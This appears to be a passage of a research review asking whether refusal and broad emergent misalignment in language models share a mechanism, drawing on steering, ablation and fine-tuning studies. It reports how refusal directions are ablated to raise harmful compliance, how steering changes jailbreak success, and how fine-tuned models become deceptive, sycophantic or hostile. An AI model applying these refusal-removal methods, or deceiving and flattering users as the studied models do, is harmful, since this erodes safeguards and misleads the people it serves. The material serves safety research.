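In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured a wider range of behaviours. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with five methods and scored the results on 18 datasets. In one set of experiments, they removed refusal using directions extracted from harmful and harmless prompts. They excluded prompts about hate speech and stereotyping to avoid overlap with the tests for bias.

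The original models complied with less than 5% of harmful requests. On validation prompts, directional ablation raised compliance to about 80% in Llama and 78% in Qwen. Siu and colleagues excluded ablation for Gemma because ablating any candidate direction changed its predictions on harmless prompts too much. A related method, which replaces the component along the direction with its average on harmless prompts instead of zero, raised Gemma's compliance to 54%.

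They summarise the side effects with a measure they call entanglement. If *y* is the original score on a dataset and *y*′ is the score after steering, then over *n* datasets:

entanglement = √[((*y*′₁ − *y*₁)² + … + (*y*′ₙ − *y*ₙ)²) / *n*]

For example, if one score rises by 3 points and another falls by 4, entanglement is √((9 + 16)/2), or about 3.5 points. Squaring the changes keeps rises and falls from canceling out and gives large changes more weight. Because this measure treats improvements and declines alike, Siu and colleagues also split it into a harmful part and a beneficial part. The squares of the two parts add up to the square of the total.

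The table gives the results in percentage points. The last two columns show how much the same scores changed when Siu and colleagues steered the models to hallucinate less or to show less bias.

| Behaviour measured | Refusal removed, total | Harmful part | Beneficial part | Hallucination steered, total | Bias steered, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 12.9 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
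| Commonsense morality | 9.7 | 9.3 | 2.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 | 3.6 | 5.5 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.7 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 2.9 | – |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

"Social behaviours" covers sycophancy, favouring the developer's own products, posing as a person, and encouraging users to become attached. "Epistemic integrity" combines a test of common misconceptions with a test of whether the model distorts a user's opinion when rephrasing it.

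These figures pool all five methods, and three of them barely reduced refusal in this setting, so a successful ablation probably has larger side effects than the table shows. Accuracy on commonsense morality, a test in which the model judges short ethical dilemmas, fell by as much as 26%.

Siu and colleagues don't report a control that steers along a random direction. The last two columns partly substitute for one, since they show the effects of steering the same models against bias and hallucination. Removing refusal affected bias and reasoning no more than those interventions did, but it affected social behaviours about three times as much, which suggests a more specific connection. However, the other interventions were also less effective at their own tasks, so they may simply have been weaker.

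Reblitz-Richardson's experiments included a better control for commonsense morality. Ablating the refusal direction impaired Llama's moral judgements, but ablating random directions did not. So at least some of Llama's decline is probably specific to the refusal direction, though OLMo showed no such connection.

### Why social behaviours get worse

A refusal direction that also controlled sycophancy and manipulation would be good evidence for the strong form of the shared-mechanism account. But some tests of those traits may be measuring refusal instead. A judge model lowers a reply's score if the reply implies that the chatbot is a person or tries to build a false friendship. When a user asks the model to be a friend or to describe its feelings, a good reply often begins by declining, and Joad and colleagues included such requests in their categories of refusal. Removing refusal could therefore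 lower the score without making the model more manipulative.

This explanation works less well for sycophancy and for favouring the developer's products, because a good answer in those cases needn't refuse anything. A model might agree with users more readily because it has become more accommodating in general. That could be a change of character or just a weaker tendency to object.

The results for epistemic integrity also suggest that ablation makes the models more accommodating. The beneficial part was larger than the harmful part, and Siu and colleagues note that ablation made both Llama and Qwen less likely to distort a user's opinion when rephrasing it. A plausible reason is that the original models soften contentious statements, while the ablated ones repeat them as asked. A malicious character would have no obvious reason to become more faithful to the user's words.

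Removing refusal also didn't necessarily make the models more willing to agree with toxic statements about demographic groups. If refusal and hostility depended on the same direction, this willingness should be one of the first things to change. However, the toxicity test requires a one-word answer, and Epifantsev and colleagues found that the refusal direction is much less active when a model has to answer with a single letter. A test with longer answers might be more sensitive.

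The benchmark scores show that removing refusal can leave bias and reasoning nearly unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single direction controls good conduct. The benchmark doesn't test whether removing refusal is enough to cause emergent misalignment, because it leaves out the open-ended questions that Betley and colleagues used to detect it, such as what the model would do with a single wish.

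The scores for the social behaviours are also less precise than they appear in the table. Each behaviour was tested with about 110 prompts, the models wrote at most 64 tokens per response, and the judge's agreement with human raters was only moderately high in earlier work (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement). Siu and colleagues treat these results as indicating trends.

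### How far the side effects depend on the model and method

Removing refusal affected social behaviours most in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on size within that family. Effects on moral and political judgements varied much more from model to model. For example, steering against hallucination shifted political answers by 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another.

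Siu and colleagues offer superposition as a hypothesis. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Removing one feature then removes part of any other feature that overlaps with it, even if the two are unrelated. Siu and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and make no causal claim about why particular traits change, so they have not tested this hypothesis.

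If a trait's direction *t* has cosine similarity *c* with the refusal direction, ablating the refusal direction reduces the component of *t* along itself from 1 to 1 − *c*², a drop of 9% when *c* = 0.3 and 49% when *c* = 0.7. Accidental overlaps are usually small in a space with thousands of dimensions, so superposition alone would more naturally explain small side effects than a large drop in one group of traits. If superposition were the only cause, we would also expect different traits to suffer in different models. This fits the results for moral judgement but not the repeated effect on social behaviours.

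The side effects also depend on how researchers remove the direction. Replacing the component along that direction with its average on harmless prompts should disturb those prompts less than setting it to zero. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacement with the average removed about twice as much refusal per unit of side effect (a ratio of 9.7, compared with 4.6 for zeroing). The advantage was small in the 3-billion-parameter version and reversed in the smallest one. The two methods also intervene at different places in the network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the replacement value, but it suggests that some side effects come from the procedure and not from a shared mechanism.

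Siu and colleagues also tried conditional steering, which intervenes only when a prompt's activations resemble those of the target prompts. This removed as much refusal as the most aggressive setting, with far fewer side effects. That makes it useful for steering a model precisely but less informative about the mechanism, because the intervention is mostly off during the other tests and has little chance to affect their results.

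*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that steering SAE features to make a model refuse more also made it more resistant to jailbreaks, including multi-turn attacks. But performance fell on several benchmarks, even for safe inputs with no apparent connection to refusal. The paper suggests that refusal features may be entangled with general capabilities. If so, removing refusal should also harm those capabilities, but Siu and colleagues found that it changed reasoning scores by less than a point. The models and methods differ, but this seems to favour the simpler explanation that pushing features to unusually high values disrupts the model.

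### Steering towards compliance

Zhong and Li ran the reverse test, changing a persona and measuring refusal. To extract their compliant-persona direction, they gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B eight instructions to be compliant and eight to be the opposite, each paired with 15 questions. They kept about 200 suitable samples for each side and took the difference between the two sides' average activations at the end of the prompt. They then added this vector at layer 20 while the models responded to 313 harmful requests.

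They sorted the replies into three groups. A reply counts as a refusal if its first 500 characters contain a stock phrase such as "I can't". Any other reply counts as a bypass if either of two classifiers labels it harmful, and is called degenerate if neither does. The table gives percentages for the main conditions, and all but the first include the compliant persona.

| Condition | Llama refusal | Llama bypass | Llama degenerate | Qwen refusal | Qwen bypass | Qwen degenerate |
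|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 69.0 | 5.1 | 25.9 |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6 | 42.2 | 56.2 | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.0 |
| Persona direction removed at layer 18 | 1.9 | 46.0 | 52.1 | 28.1 | 40.9 | 31.0 |
| Persona direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 67.1 | 6.4 | 26.5 |
| Persona direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9 | 10.2 | 3.8 | 75.7 | 12.8 | 11.5 |
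| Persona direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8 | 18.8 | 31.3 | 38.3 | 27.8 | 33.9 |
| Random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6 | 44.4 | 54.0 | 32.3 | 30.4 | 37.4 |
| Refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6 | 95.8 | 1.6 | 23.0 | 66.1 | 10.9 |
| Refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8 | 30.7 | 26.5 | 69.6 | 16.9 | 13.4 |

Steering almost eliminated recognisable refusals in Llama and roughly halved them in Qwen. But only 42% of Llama's steered replies counted as harmful, and 56% were classed as degenerate. Zhong and Li describe the degenerate group as typically incoherent or off-topic, but it is a leftover category. About a quarter of Qwen's replies were in it without steering, and an unsteered model is unlikely to write nonsense that often. Some of these replies may be refusals that don't use any of the listed stock phrases, or answers too vague for either classifier to flag.

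On 50 harmless questions, the steered models stayed fully coherent and never refused, so general damage probably doesn't explain the loss of refusal. The safety experiments still need a condition that adds a random vector of the same size, because the random control in the table only tests whether removing any direction would restore refusal. It doesn't test whether adding any large vector would suppress it.

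### What the rescue experiment can show

Zhong and Li present the restoration of refusal as their strongest evidence. In Llama, removing the persona direction at layer 20 brings refusal back to 96.8%, almost the original level. But layer 20 is also where they added the persona vector, and the removal comes immediately afterwards. If *h* is the activation, *v* is the persona vector and *u* is the unit vector in the same direction, the two steps give:

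(*h* + *αv*) − ((*h* + *αv*)·*u*)*u* = *h* − (*h*·*u*)*u*

The steering strength *α* has dropped out, so the model is in exactly the same state as if Zhong and Li had only ablated the persona direction, without first adding the persona. Refusal returns because the ablation removes what the steering added. The result does show that the unsteered Llama can refuse normally without any component along this direction at layer 20.

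The failure at layer 18 is equally uninformative, because removing the direction there can't affect a vector added two layers later. Zhong and Li still count this failure as part of the evidence that the persona acts within a narrow band of late layers.

Only the later layers provide a real test, because by then the model has had time to use the added vector. Removing the direction at layer 22 restored Llama's refusal rate to 85.9%, compared with 1.6% for a random direction at the same layer. Removing it at layer 24 restored the rate to only 49.8%. This suggests that most of the vector's influence still lies along the original direction at layer 22, and that the model has converted much of it into another form by layer 24. Qwen shows a similar decline between the two layers.

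Zhong and Li conclude that a persona controls whether the model expresses a refusal it has already computed. But this order comes partly from the experiment's design, because a vector added at layer 20 can't change what earlier layers do, except through the words the model has already written. If a persona normally affects how the model first judges a request, this experiment would miss that effect. Adding the vector at several earlier layers, or setting up the persona with a prompt and patching activations layer by layer, would better show where the effect begins.

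The attempts to restore refusal by adding the refusal direction are also hard to interpret. Adding it at layer 22 partly worked, but adding it at layer 14 seemed to make Llama far more harmful, with 95.8% of replies counted as bypasses. The other measures contradict that figure. A separate judge, which scores the usable harmful information in a reply from 0 to 3, gave an average of 0.01, compared with 0.61 for persona steering alone. One of the two classifiers flagged nearly all the replies as unsafe, while the other gave them very low scores. Adding the direction at layer 14 may have produced unusual text that the first classifier mislabeled. Zhong and Li acknowledge that it may introduce a separate kind of failure, and they base their main claim on the removal experiments instead.

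### Whether compliance is a character

It matters to the persona-selection account whether this vector represents a character, and the instructions suggest it represents something narrower. Some of the compliant instructions describe a kind of person, such as an "unrestricted expert" or a professional talking to a colleague, but others only tell the model not to replace answers with warnings or refusals. The opposing instructions include "Withhold all technical details" and "Refuse to share any substantive information". Subtracting one set of activations from the other yields a direction that separates answering from refusing, whatever else it contains, so it isn't surprising that moving along it reduces refusal.

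The compliant vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only weakly negative, so Zhong and Li argue that it isn't just the refusal direction reversed. This rules out simple cancellation, but it doesn't establish that one vector represents identity and the other refusal, since Wollschläger and colleagues found perpendicular directions that both control refusal. The compliant vector also has little overlap with the assistant axis, a direction that separates the model's default character from others, so steering along the compliant vector may not take the model far from its usual character.

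If an intervention makes the model adopt a character, other traits should change too. An unrestricted expert, for example, might be more confident, more technical and less concerned about the user's feelings. If the intervention only makes the model more willing to comply, little would change except how often it declines. The safety experiments measure only refusal and harmful content, so they can't distinguish these possibilities.

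In a separate experiment, Zhong and Li extracted directions for eight more recognisable character traits, in four opposing pairs such as evil and nurturing or hostile and patient. Steering towards the unpleasant traits made replies more hostile, and steering towards the pleasant ones made replies more attentive to the user's emotions. The two directions in each pair had roughly opposite effects, although the researchers had extracted them independently. These directions seem to control general dispositions, but the safety experiments use only the compliant one. Steering towards cruelty and counting refusals would be a stronger test, as long as the instructions used to extract the cruelty direction never mention refusing.

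### Steering other behaviours

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested steering towards behaviours other than compliance in models of several families and sizes. Depending on the behaviour, steering raised the success rate of jailbreak attacks by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%. The effect was stronger for simple attacks that insert the harmful request into a fixed template. The paper attributes these changes to overlap between the steering vectors and the part of the activation space that controls refusal.

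Siu and colleagues found almost no such effect. Steering against bias or hallucination changed the rate of compliance with harmful requests by less than one percentage point. The prompts may explain the difference. Their experiments used plainly harmful requests, which the models refused more than 95% of the time. A jailbreak template is meant to bring the model closer to complying, so a small shift along the refusal direction might then change whether it complies.

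If steering vectors affect jailbreaks because they overlap with the refusal directions, removing the overlapping part of each vector should eliminate most of that effect while leaving the intended behaviour largely intact. Any remaining effect would need another explanation, such as a change in the model's character.

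## Cases where broad misalignment and loss of refusal come apart

If one direction controls both refusal and general good conduct, a model that loses one through fine-tuning should also lose at least some of the other. Betley and colleagues examined this by comparing models trained on insecure code with models trained to comply with harmful requests.

### Insecure code and compliance training

In the compliance training that yongzx describes in *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*, 98% of the examples were ordinary helpful answers. In the other 2%, the assistant complied with a harmful request, such as how to extract poison from a nightshade plant. The resulting models refused harmful requests less often than the insecure-code models did, but the insecure-code models behaved worse overall on a wider set of tests covering deception, false statements of fact and unethical choices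 made for reward.

Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight neutral questions and 6% of the time to a set of 48. They fixed the 48 in advance but picked the eight afterwards because those questions drew interesting behaviour, so the 6% is probably more representative. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the insecure-code half of the experiment on GPT-4o and also measured refusal. The table gives percentages.

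| Measure | Trained on insecure code | Trained on secure code | Not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 98.1 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Misaligned answers to the eight neutral questions | 7.5 | 0.2 | – |
| Accuracy on a deception test | 26.9 | 50.0 | 51.4 |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | 63.5 | 83.0 | 75.5 |

The insecure-code model still refused almost every harmful request, although it had become much less honest and was sometimes hostile, depending on the question. When asked for a wish, it scored 65.9% for alignment, compared with 98.0% for the secure-code model. When a user complained of boredom, it scored 94.9%, compared with 97.4% for the secure-code model.

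### Why it matters that each can change alone

Neuropsychologists use the term double dissociation for a pair of cases in which each of two abilities fails while the other survives. The pair is stronger evidence of separate mechanisms than a single case, because one underlying quantity can explain either case but not both. Suppose a quantity *s* measures how active a shared safety direction is, and a model refuses harmful requests when *s* is above 0.5 and stays civil when *s* is above 0.2. Training that lowers *s* to 0.3 produces a model that complies with harmful requests but remains civil. No value of *s* produces a hostile model that refuses. Swapping the two thresholds would allow a hostile model that refuses, but not a civil one that complies.

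The strong form of the shared-mechanism account could still hold if training on insecure code lowered the refusal direction's activation on neutral questions but left it high on harmful requests. But Epifantsev and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B the direction is already far less active on harmless prompts than on plainly harmful ones, so training would have little activation to lower there. Researchers could test this by measuring the direction's activation on both kinds of prompt in a model trained on insecure code.

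A more serious weakness is the small share of harmful examples in the compliance data. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used datasets of 6,000 examples that mixed good and bad ones. Broad misalignment appeared when about 25% of the health advice was bad, or 75% of the code was insecure. A dataset with 2% harmful examples might have enough of them to weaken refusal but too few to produce hostility. The comparison would be fairer with a model whose whole post-training favoured compliance.

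### Misalignment without refusal training

OpenAI trained a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o by removing safety-related queries and refusals from its post-training data, then using a reward model to train it to answer every query. On 44 questions meant to reveal misalignment, it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time. These failures were in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. The researchers think that training the model to answer everything probably caused them. A lack of refusal training therefore seems to do some harm beyond the loss of refusals, but it didn't make the model generally hostile.

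The researchers then fine-tuned the helpful-only and ordinary versions of GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in eight fields, including law, car maintenance and personal finance. Both versions became broadly misaligned to a similar degree, even though the helpful-only model already refused little before this fine-tuning.

Helpful-only models may still have some refusal behavior to lose. OpenAI's helpful-only version of o3-mini, a reasoning model, still refuses requests in some domains. Training for helpfulness could also have given these models a general tendency to treat users well, which training on bad advice might then damage. Emergent misalignment in helpful-only models is therefore strong evidence against refusal as the route to it, but weaker evidence against shared mechanisms in general.

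Refusal training did make a difference in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and a grader rewards some of them, in this case the inaccurate ones. The helpful-only o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. The researchers suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more in this kind of training. A model that is already willing to say harmful things will produce more of them for the grader to reward, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains every model on the same bad answers. Safety training could therefore make reinforcement learning less likely to misalign a model, even if misalignment isn't caused by the loss of that safety training.

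The results for base models are less clear. Schreiber and Goldstein trained DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version on secure and insecure code, twice each, and scored alignment from 0 to 10. In the post-trained model, the insecure-code version scored 3.06 and 4.42 points lower than the secure-code version. In the base model, the gaps were 1.34 and 2.29 points, and only the larger was statistically significant. Post-training seems to increase the effect, which would fit the idea that insecure code weakens something post-training added. It would also fit the persona account, since a base model has no settled Assistant character to replace.

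Schreiber and Goldstein favour the erosion explanation, partly because models that started out better aligned lost more alignment when trained on insecure code. But the starting alignment score did not predict the gap between insecure and secure training (*r* = −0.15), which is their measure of emergent misalignment. They acknowledge that well-aligned models may lose more alignment from any fine-tuning.

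### The same code with a different reason

Giordani notes that broad misalignment did not appear when Betley and colleagues presented the insecure code as teaching material. The persona account attributes this to the innocent motive behind the code, but a purely mechanical account can explain it in at least two ways without referring to an author.

One is that the request makes the training answer less surprising, so the weights change less. Fine-tuning usually minimises −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the next token of the training answer. The push on that token's score is:

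push = 1 − *p*

Suppose a vulnerable line of code has a probability of 0.05 when nobody asks for it and 0.7 when the user does. Training on that line then pushes with a strength of 0.95 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. The weaker push should change the weights less and so do less damage elsewhere. But this explains only the size of the changes, and Giordani found that the two datasets also push the weights in different directions.

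The other explanation, which fits Li and colleagues' results, is that the model learns to behave badly only when a request is worded like its training prompts. If every training prompt mentions a class on computer security, a question about dinner guests is too different to trigger the bad behaviour.

Researchers could separate these explanations from the persona account by giving the requests an equally specific detail that doesn't excuse the code, such as that real customers will use it to make payments. They would also need to keep the updates the same size. If the broad effect returned on neutral questions, similarity of wording would be a poor explanation, because the teaching and payment requests are equally unlike those questions.

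### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting deliberately uses the framing effect. The developer trains the model on prompts that include an instruction to produce the bad behaviour, then removes the instruction when people use the model. In one experiment on GPT-4.1-mini that Schreiber and Goldstein cite, this cut emergent misalignment from about 20% to about 3%. For models trained on insecure code, an effective instruction is "You are a malicious, evil assistant".

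This result is a problem for the strong form of the shared-mechanism account. A safety-trained model would normally resist an instruction to be evil, so training it to follow one should weaken refusal at least as much as training on the code alone. If general good conduct depended on the same direction as refusal, inoculation should make broad misalignment worse.

The persona account handles the result more naturally. By Bayes' rule, each example multiplies the odds that the Assistant is malicious rather than decent by this ratio:

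P(code | prompt, malicious) / P(code | prompt, decent)

With invented numbers, the ratio might be 0.5/0.01 = 50 for unrequested insecure code. With the instruction in place, a decent but obedient assistant might also write the code, and the ratio could fall to 0.5/0.45, or about 1.1. But if we take the formula literally, even a ratio of 1.1 becomes overwhelming when multiplied across a few hundred examples. The formula therefore works only if the ratio is almost exactly 1, or if models learn much less from each example than an ideal Bayesian would.

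Inoculation also leaves some misalignment behind. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested inoculated versions of GPT-4.1 with system prompts that evoked the training data, such as one telling the model that it writes insecure code. These prompts brought the misalignment back. They didn't do this to the original model or to one trained on secure code, so the prompts alone don't explain the misalignment.

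Both accounts can explain this finding. A distribution over personas can shift with context, and a prompt about insecure code makes malicious personas more likely. The prompt also makes the input more like the training data, which is all Li and colleagues' explanation requires. The finding shows that a model that rarely gives misaligned answers to neutral questions can still be misaligned in other contexts. The same caution applies to the educational and compliance-trained models.

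### A shift in historical period

Broad changes can occur when the training data has nothing to do with safety, which is evidence that they do not require damage to safety mechanisms. The clearest example is the model trained on archaic bird names, which answered unrelated questions as though it were living in the nineteenth century.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a suitable test for whether a model has taken on a nineteenth-century point of view. A judge model checks whether answers to questions about the current year, ruler or technology treat the nineteenth century as the speaker's own present. Mentioning telegraphs isn't enough on its own, and refusing or avoiding a question about the date doesn't count either.

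A shared direction for historical period could explain the bird-names result without the model adopting a character. Archaic bird names and telegraphs occur together in old books, so training on the names might move activations towards those typical of nineteenth-century text in general. The persona account would be better supported if the model also acquired traits that are specific to a particular sort of person, such as a naturalist's interests, and not common to old texts.

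### Eight misaligned behaviours measured separately

A single misalignment rate can hide which traits have changed. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) therefore built EMERGE, a benchmark that scores eight behaviours separately using 3,202 test prompts. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They excluded test prompts on the same subject as the training data, since a model trained on bad medical advice would be expected to give bad medical answers.

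Each of the 104 fine-tuned models also had a control model. For 12 of the 13 datasets, the control was trained on the same prompts with good answers. For the remaining dataset, insecure code, it was trained on secure code with different prompts.

If *r* is a behaviour's rate before fine-tuning and *r*′ is its rate afterwards, the benchmark reports the shift as a share of the room left for the behaviour to increase:

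Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

For example, a rise from 10% to 55% gives Δ = 0.45/0.9 = 0.5. This scaling matters most for deception, because the tests pressured models to deny facts and the original models already did so in 40 to 70% of them. The table shows average shifts for the misaligned models and their controls.

| Behaviour | Bad training answers | Good training answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 |
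| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 |
| Anti-human sentiment | 0.232 | 0.002 |
| Abusive or toxic content | 0.213 | −0.001 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 0.042 | −0.021 |

The controls hardly changed, except that they became less deceptive, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the shifts. Loss of ability does not explain much of them either, because the misaligned models' scores on three capability tests fell by only 1.4 percentage points on average.

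The judge models could mark any reply as a refusal instead of scoring it, so Domingues and colleagues could track refusal separately. The next table compares the change in refusal with three of the behaviours in each model.

| Model | Deception | Anti-human sentiment | Dangerous content | Change in refusal rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.641 | 0.462 | 0.643 | −6.3 |
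| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.446 | 0.354 | 0.275 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.408 | 0.235 | 0.172 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.587 | 0.241 | 0.083 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.583 | 0.254 | 0.105 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.334 | 0.244 | 0.088 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.425 | 0.066 | 0.032 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.0 |

The last column shows little change in refusal, probably because it averages over all the test prompts, many of which give a model no reason to refuse. Dangerous requests make up about an eighth of the prompts. If refusals of those requests fell by 50 points and nothing else changed, the average would fall by only about 6 points. In Ministral, the share of answers containing dangerous content rose by 58 points, so this model very likely lost much of its refusal along with its other good conduct.

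The Gemma 3 models are better examples of broad misalignment without loss of refusal. In the 12-billion-parameter version, anti-human answers rose from almost none to about 24%, while dangerous content rose by only 8 percentage points and refusals became slightly more common. Whether bad training data damages refusal therefore seems to depend on the model, which we would not expect if a single direction controlled all good conduct.

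### Which behaviours move together

Domingues and colleagues also measured how closely the eight behaviours vary together. They used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of behaviours that accounts for the most variation, then the combination that accounts for most of the rest, and so on. The first component explained 77.5% of the variance, and all eight behaviours contributed to it in the same direction. If *p*ᵢ is each component's share, the effective number of dimensions is:

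1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*₈²) = 1.63

Shuffling the data to break any connection between behaviours gave a figure of 7.38. This looks like good evidence that the behaviours share a mechanism or a character.

The evidence that the eight behaviours share a mechanism is weaker than it looks, because each dataset's average was subtracted before the analysis. The remaining variation is mostly between models, and some models are easier to change than others. Ministral shifted a lot on everything and Qwen3.8-27B on nothing, perhaps because the trainable adapters reached only part of Qwen's unusual architecture. A model that fine-tuning changes more would score higher on all eight behaviours even if each had its own mechanism.

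Deception and help with weapons followed the common pattern least closely. Deception dominated the second component (9.8% of the variance) and help with weapons dominated the third (4.1%). The judges also agreed least with human ratings on these two behaviours, so part of the difference may be measurement error.

In Schreiber and Goldstein's results, too, truthfulness and general alignment did not always decline together. Insecure code harmed at least one of them in 15 model runs, but harmed both in only five of those runs. Truthfulness usually declined as the model learned the coding task, while general alignment tended to decline later.

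Models with the same score on Betley and colleagues' eight questions can still behave quite differently. On the behaviour where two such models differed most, the gap was typically 0.28. Training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those questions in the eight open models, yet it shifted discrimination by 0.18. A compliance-trained model that gives civil answers to the original questions might therefore have changed in ways those questions don't measure.

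### Sycophancy as several behaviours

Sycophancy covers several traits that can change separately. In the EMERGE results, models became more likely to match a user's political views (a shift of 0.248) and to accept a user's wrong answer (0.125). They did not become more likely to abandon a correct answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" (0.005, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.126 to 0.033).

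Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for separate directions behind three related behaviours:

- sycophantic agreement, in which the model repeats a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, despite knowing the right answer
- genuine agreement, in which the user's claim is true
- sycophantic praise, in which the model flatters the user, whether or not it agrees

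Researchers computed difference-in-means directions from arithmetic problems and simple factual questions. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. This fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The praise direction's similarity to both stayed below 0.2 in all layers. Steering along any one direction strongly changed the corresponding behaviour and had very little effect on the other two. Smaller Llama and Qwen models showed the same pattern.

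The separation of praise from agreement is convincing, since praise concerns the tone of the reply and agreement concerns its content. The two kinds of agreement are harder to interpret because they differ by definition in whether the claim is true. Their directions may separate partly because the model represents truth, rather than because it has a special mechanism for sycophancy. The early layers seem to use one signal for both kinds of agreement, which later layers combine with information about correctness.

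These results make shared mechanisms harder to infer from behaviour. If fine-tuning made a model both more flattering and more willing to accept false claims, a common direction would be an unlikely cause, because steering can change either one alone. The persona account could easily explain the combination, since a flatterer would do both. It would be useful to test whether fine-tuning on praise also increases agreement, which Vennemeyer and colleagues didn't do.

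### How reliable the broad effect is

Emergent misalignment depends heavily on the model and the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein found it in both training runs for only two of 12 open models trained on insecure code, but for all 12 when trained on reckless medical advice. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025), Qwen-32B gave misaligned answers 18 to 39% of the time after training on narrow bad advice, while the coding version of the model did so 6% of the time after training on insecure code. Conclusions drawn from insecure code may therefore not hold for other datasets.

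Training for longer than necessary also affects whether broad misalignment appears. In the insecure-code runs where it did, Schreiber and Goldstein's models had on average learned 93% of the coding task before their alignment measurably declined. Stopping early often kept most of the coding skill and avoided broad misalignment. When models were trained on medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier, and no stopping point avoided it while keeping 90% of the task performance. This difference fits Li and colleagues' explanation, since questions about harm are closer to medicine than to programming.

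OpenAI researchers found that training on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to realign a misaligned GPT-4o almost completely. Training on good health advice worked nearly as well, even though the misalignment had come from code. This quick recovery may suggest that the misaligned model still had its original good behaviour and had only been switched away from it, as the persona account would predict.

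Rao, Gong and colleagues (July 2026) showed in *An Emergent Mirage* how a recovery like this can be misleading. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round made the model misaligned, and about 40 safe examples seemed to realign it. The model then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice, so the safe training also seemed to have protected it from becoming misaligned again.

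But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. They conclude in the abstract that the rapid realignment also largely disappeared. The results section is less clear, and the caption to the relevant graph still describes realignment soon after the change, so the loss of immunity is better supported. They also tested only one model, mainly on one dataset.

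Longer answers could have this effect because they contain more tokens to learn from, so 40 long examples provide more training than 40 short ones. They may also teach a more careful style that carries over to the test questions. Neither explanation requires the model to return to an earlier character. OpenAI's result may have a different cause, since a different model recovered there from different data, but matching answer lengths would be an easy way to check.

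The length problem affects claims about recovery more than the separation of refusal from broad misalignment. Rao and colleagues reproduced the initial misalignment and saw no strong change on a standard set of harmful requests, similar to what Schreiber and Goldstein found with insecure code. Length could still distort comparisons involving refusal, because refusals are usually shorter than answers and training a model to refuse or comply also teaches it how much to write. The EMERGE controls match the training prompts in most cases, but the good and bad answers may still differ in length.

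## Testing whether the shared mechanism represents a character

Fine-tuning can make a model hostile while leaving its refusals almost intact, so the mechanism behind broad misalignment probably isn't the refusal direction. It may instead represent a character. Three kinds of evidence would support this:

- The mechanism activates on a particular kind of character in pretraining text, whatever the subject of the text.
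- It exists in the base model, before any post-training.
- Changing it moves traits in the combination that such a character would have, and leaves other traits alone.

Each of these could have another explanation. A feature for violence would activate on stories about murderers, base models represent grammar and geography as well as people, and general damage can change many traits at once. But the test could also fail because, as Marks and colleagues note, post-training could have built the Assistant from scratch, with internal representations unlike those of any character in the pretraining text.

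### The toxic persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers looked for features that become more active when GPT-4o turns misaligned. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data. They compared each feature's average activation on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and selected 1,000 whose activation had risen. Of these, they kept the ten that caused the most misalignment when added to the original model, at strengths that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

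Feature 10, the "toxic persona", was the most effective. In web text, it activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, and it also activates on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Steering GPT-4o with it made the model answer like a comically evil character. Steering misaligned models in the opposite direction suppressed their misalignment.

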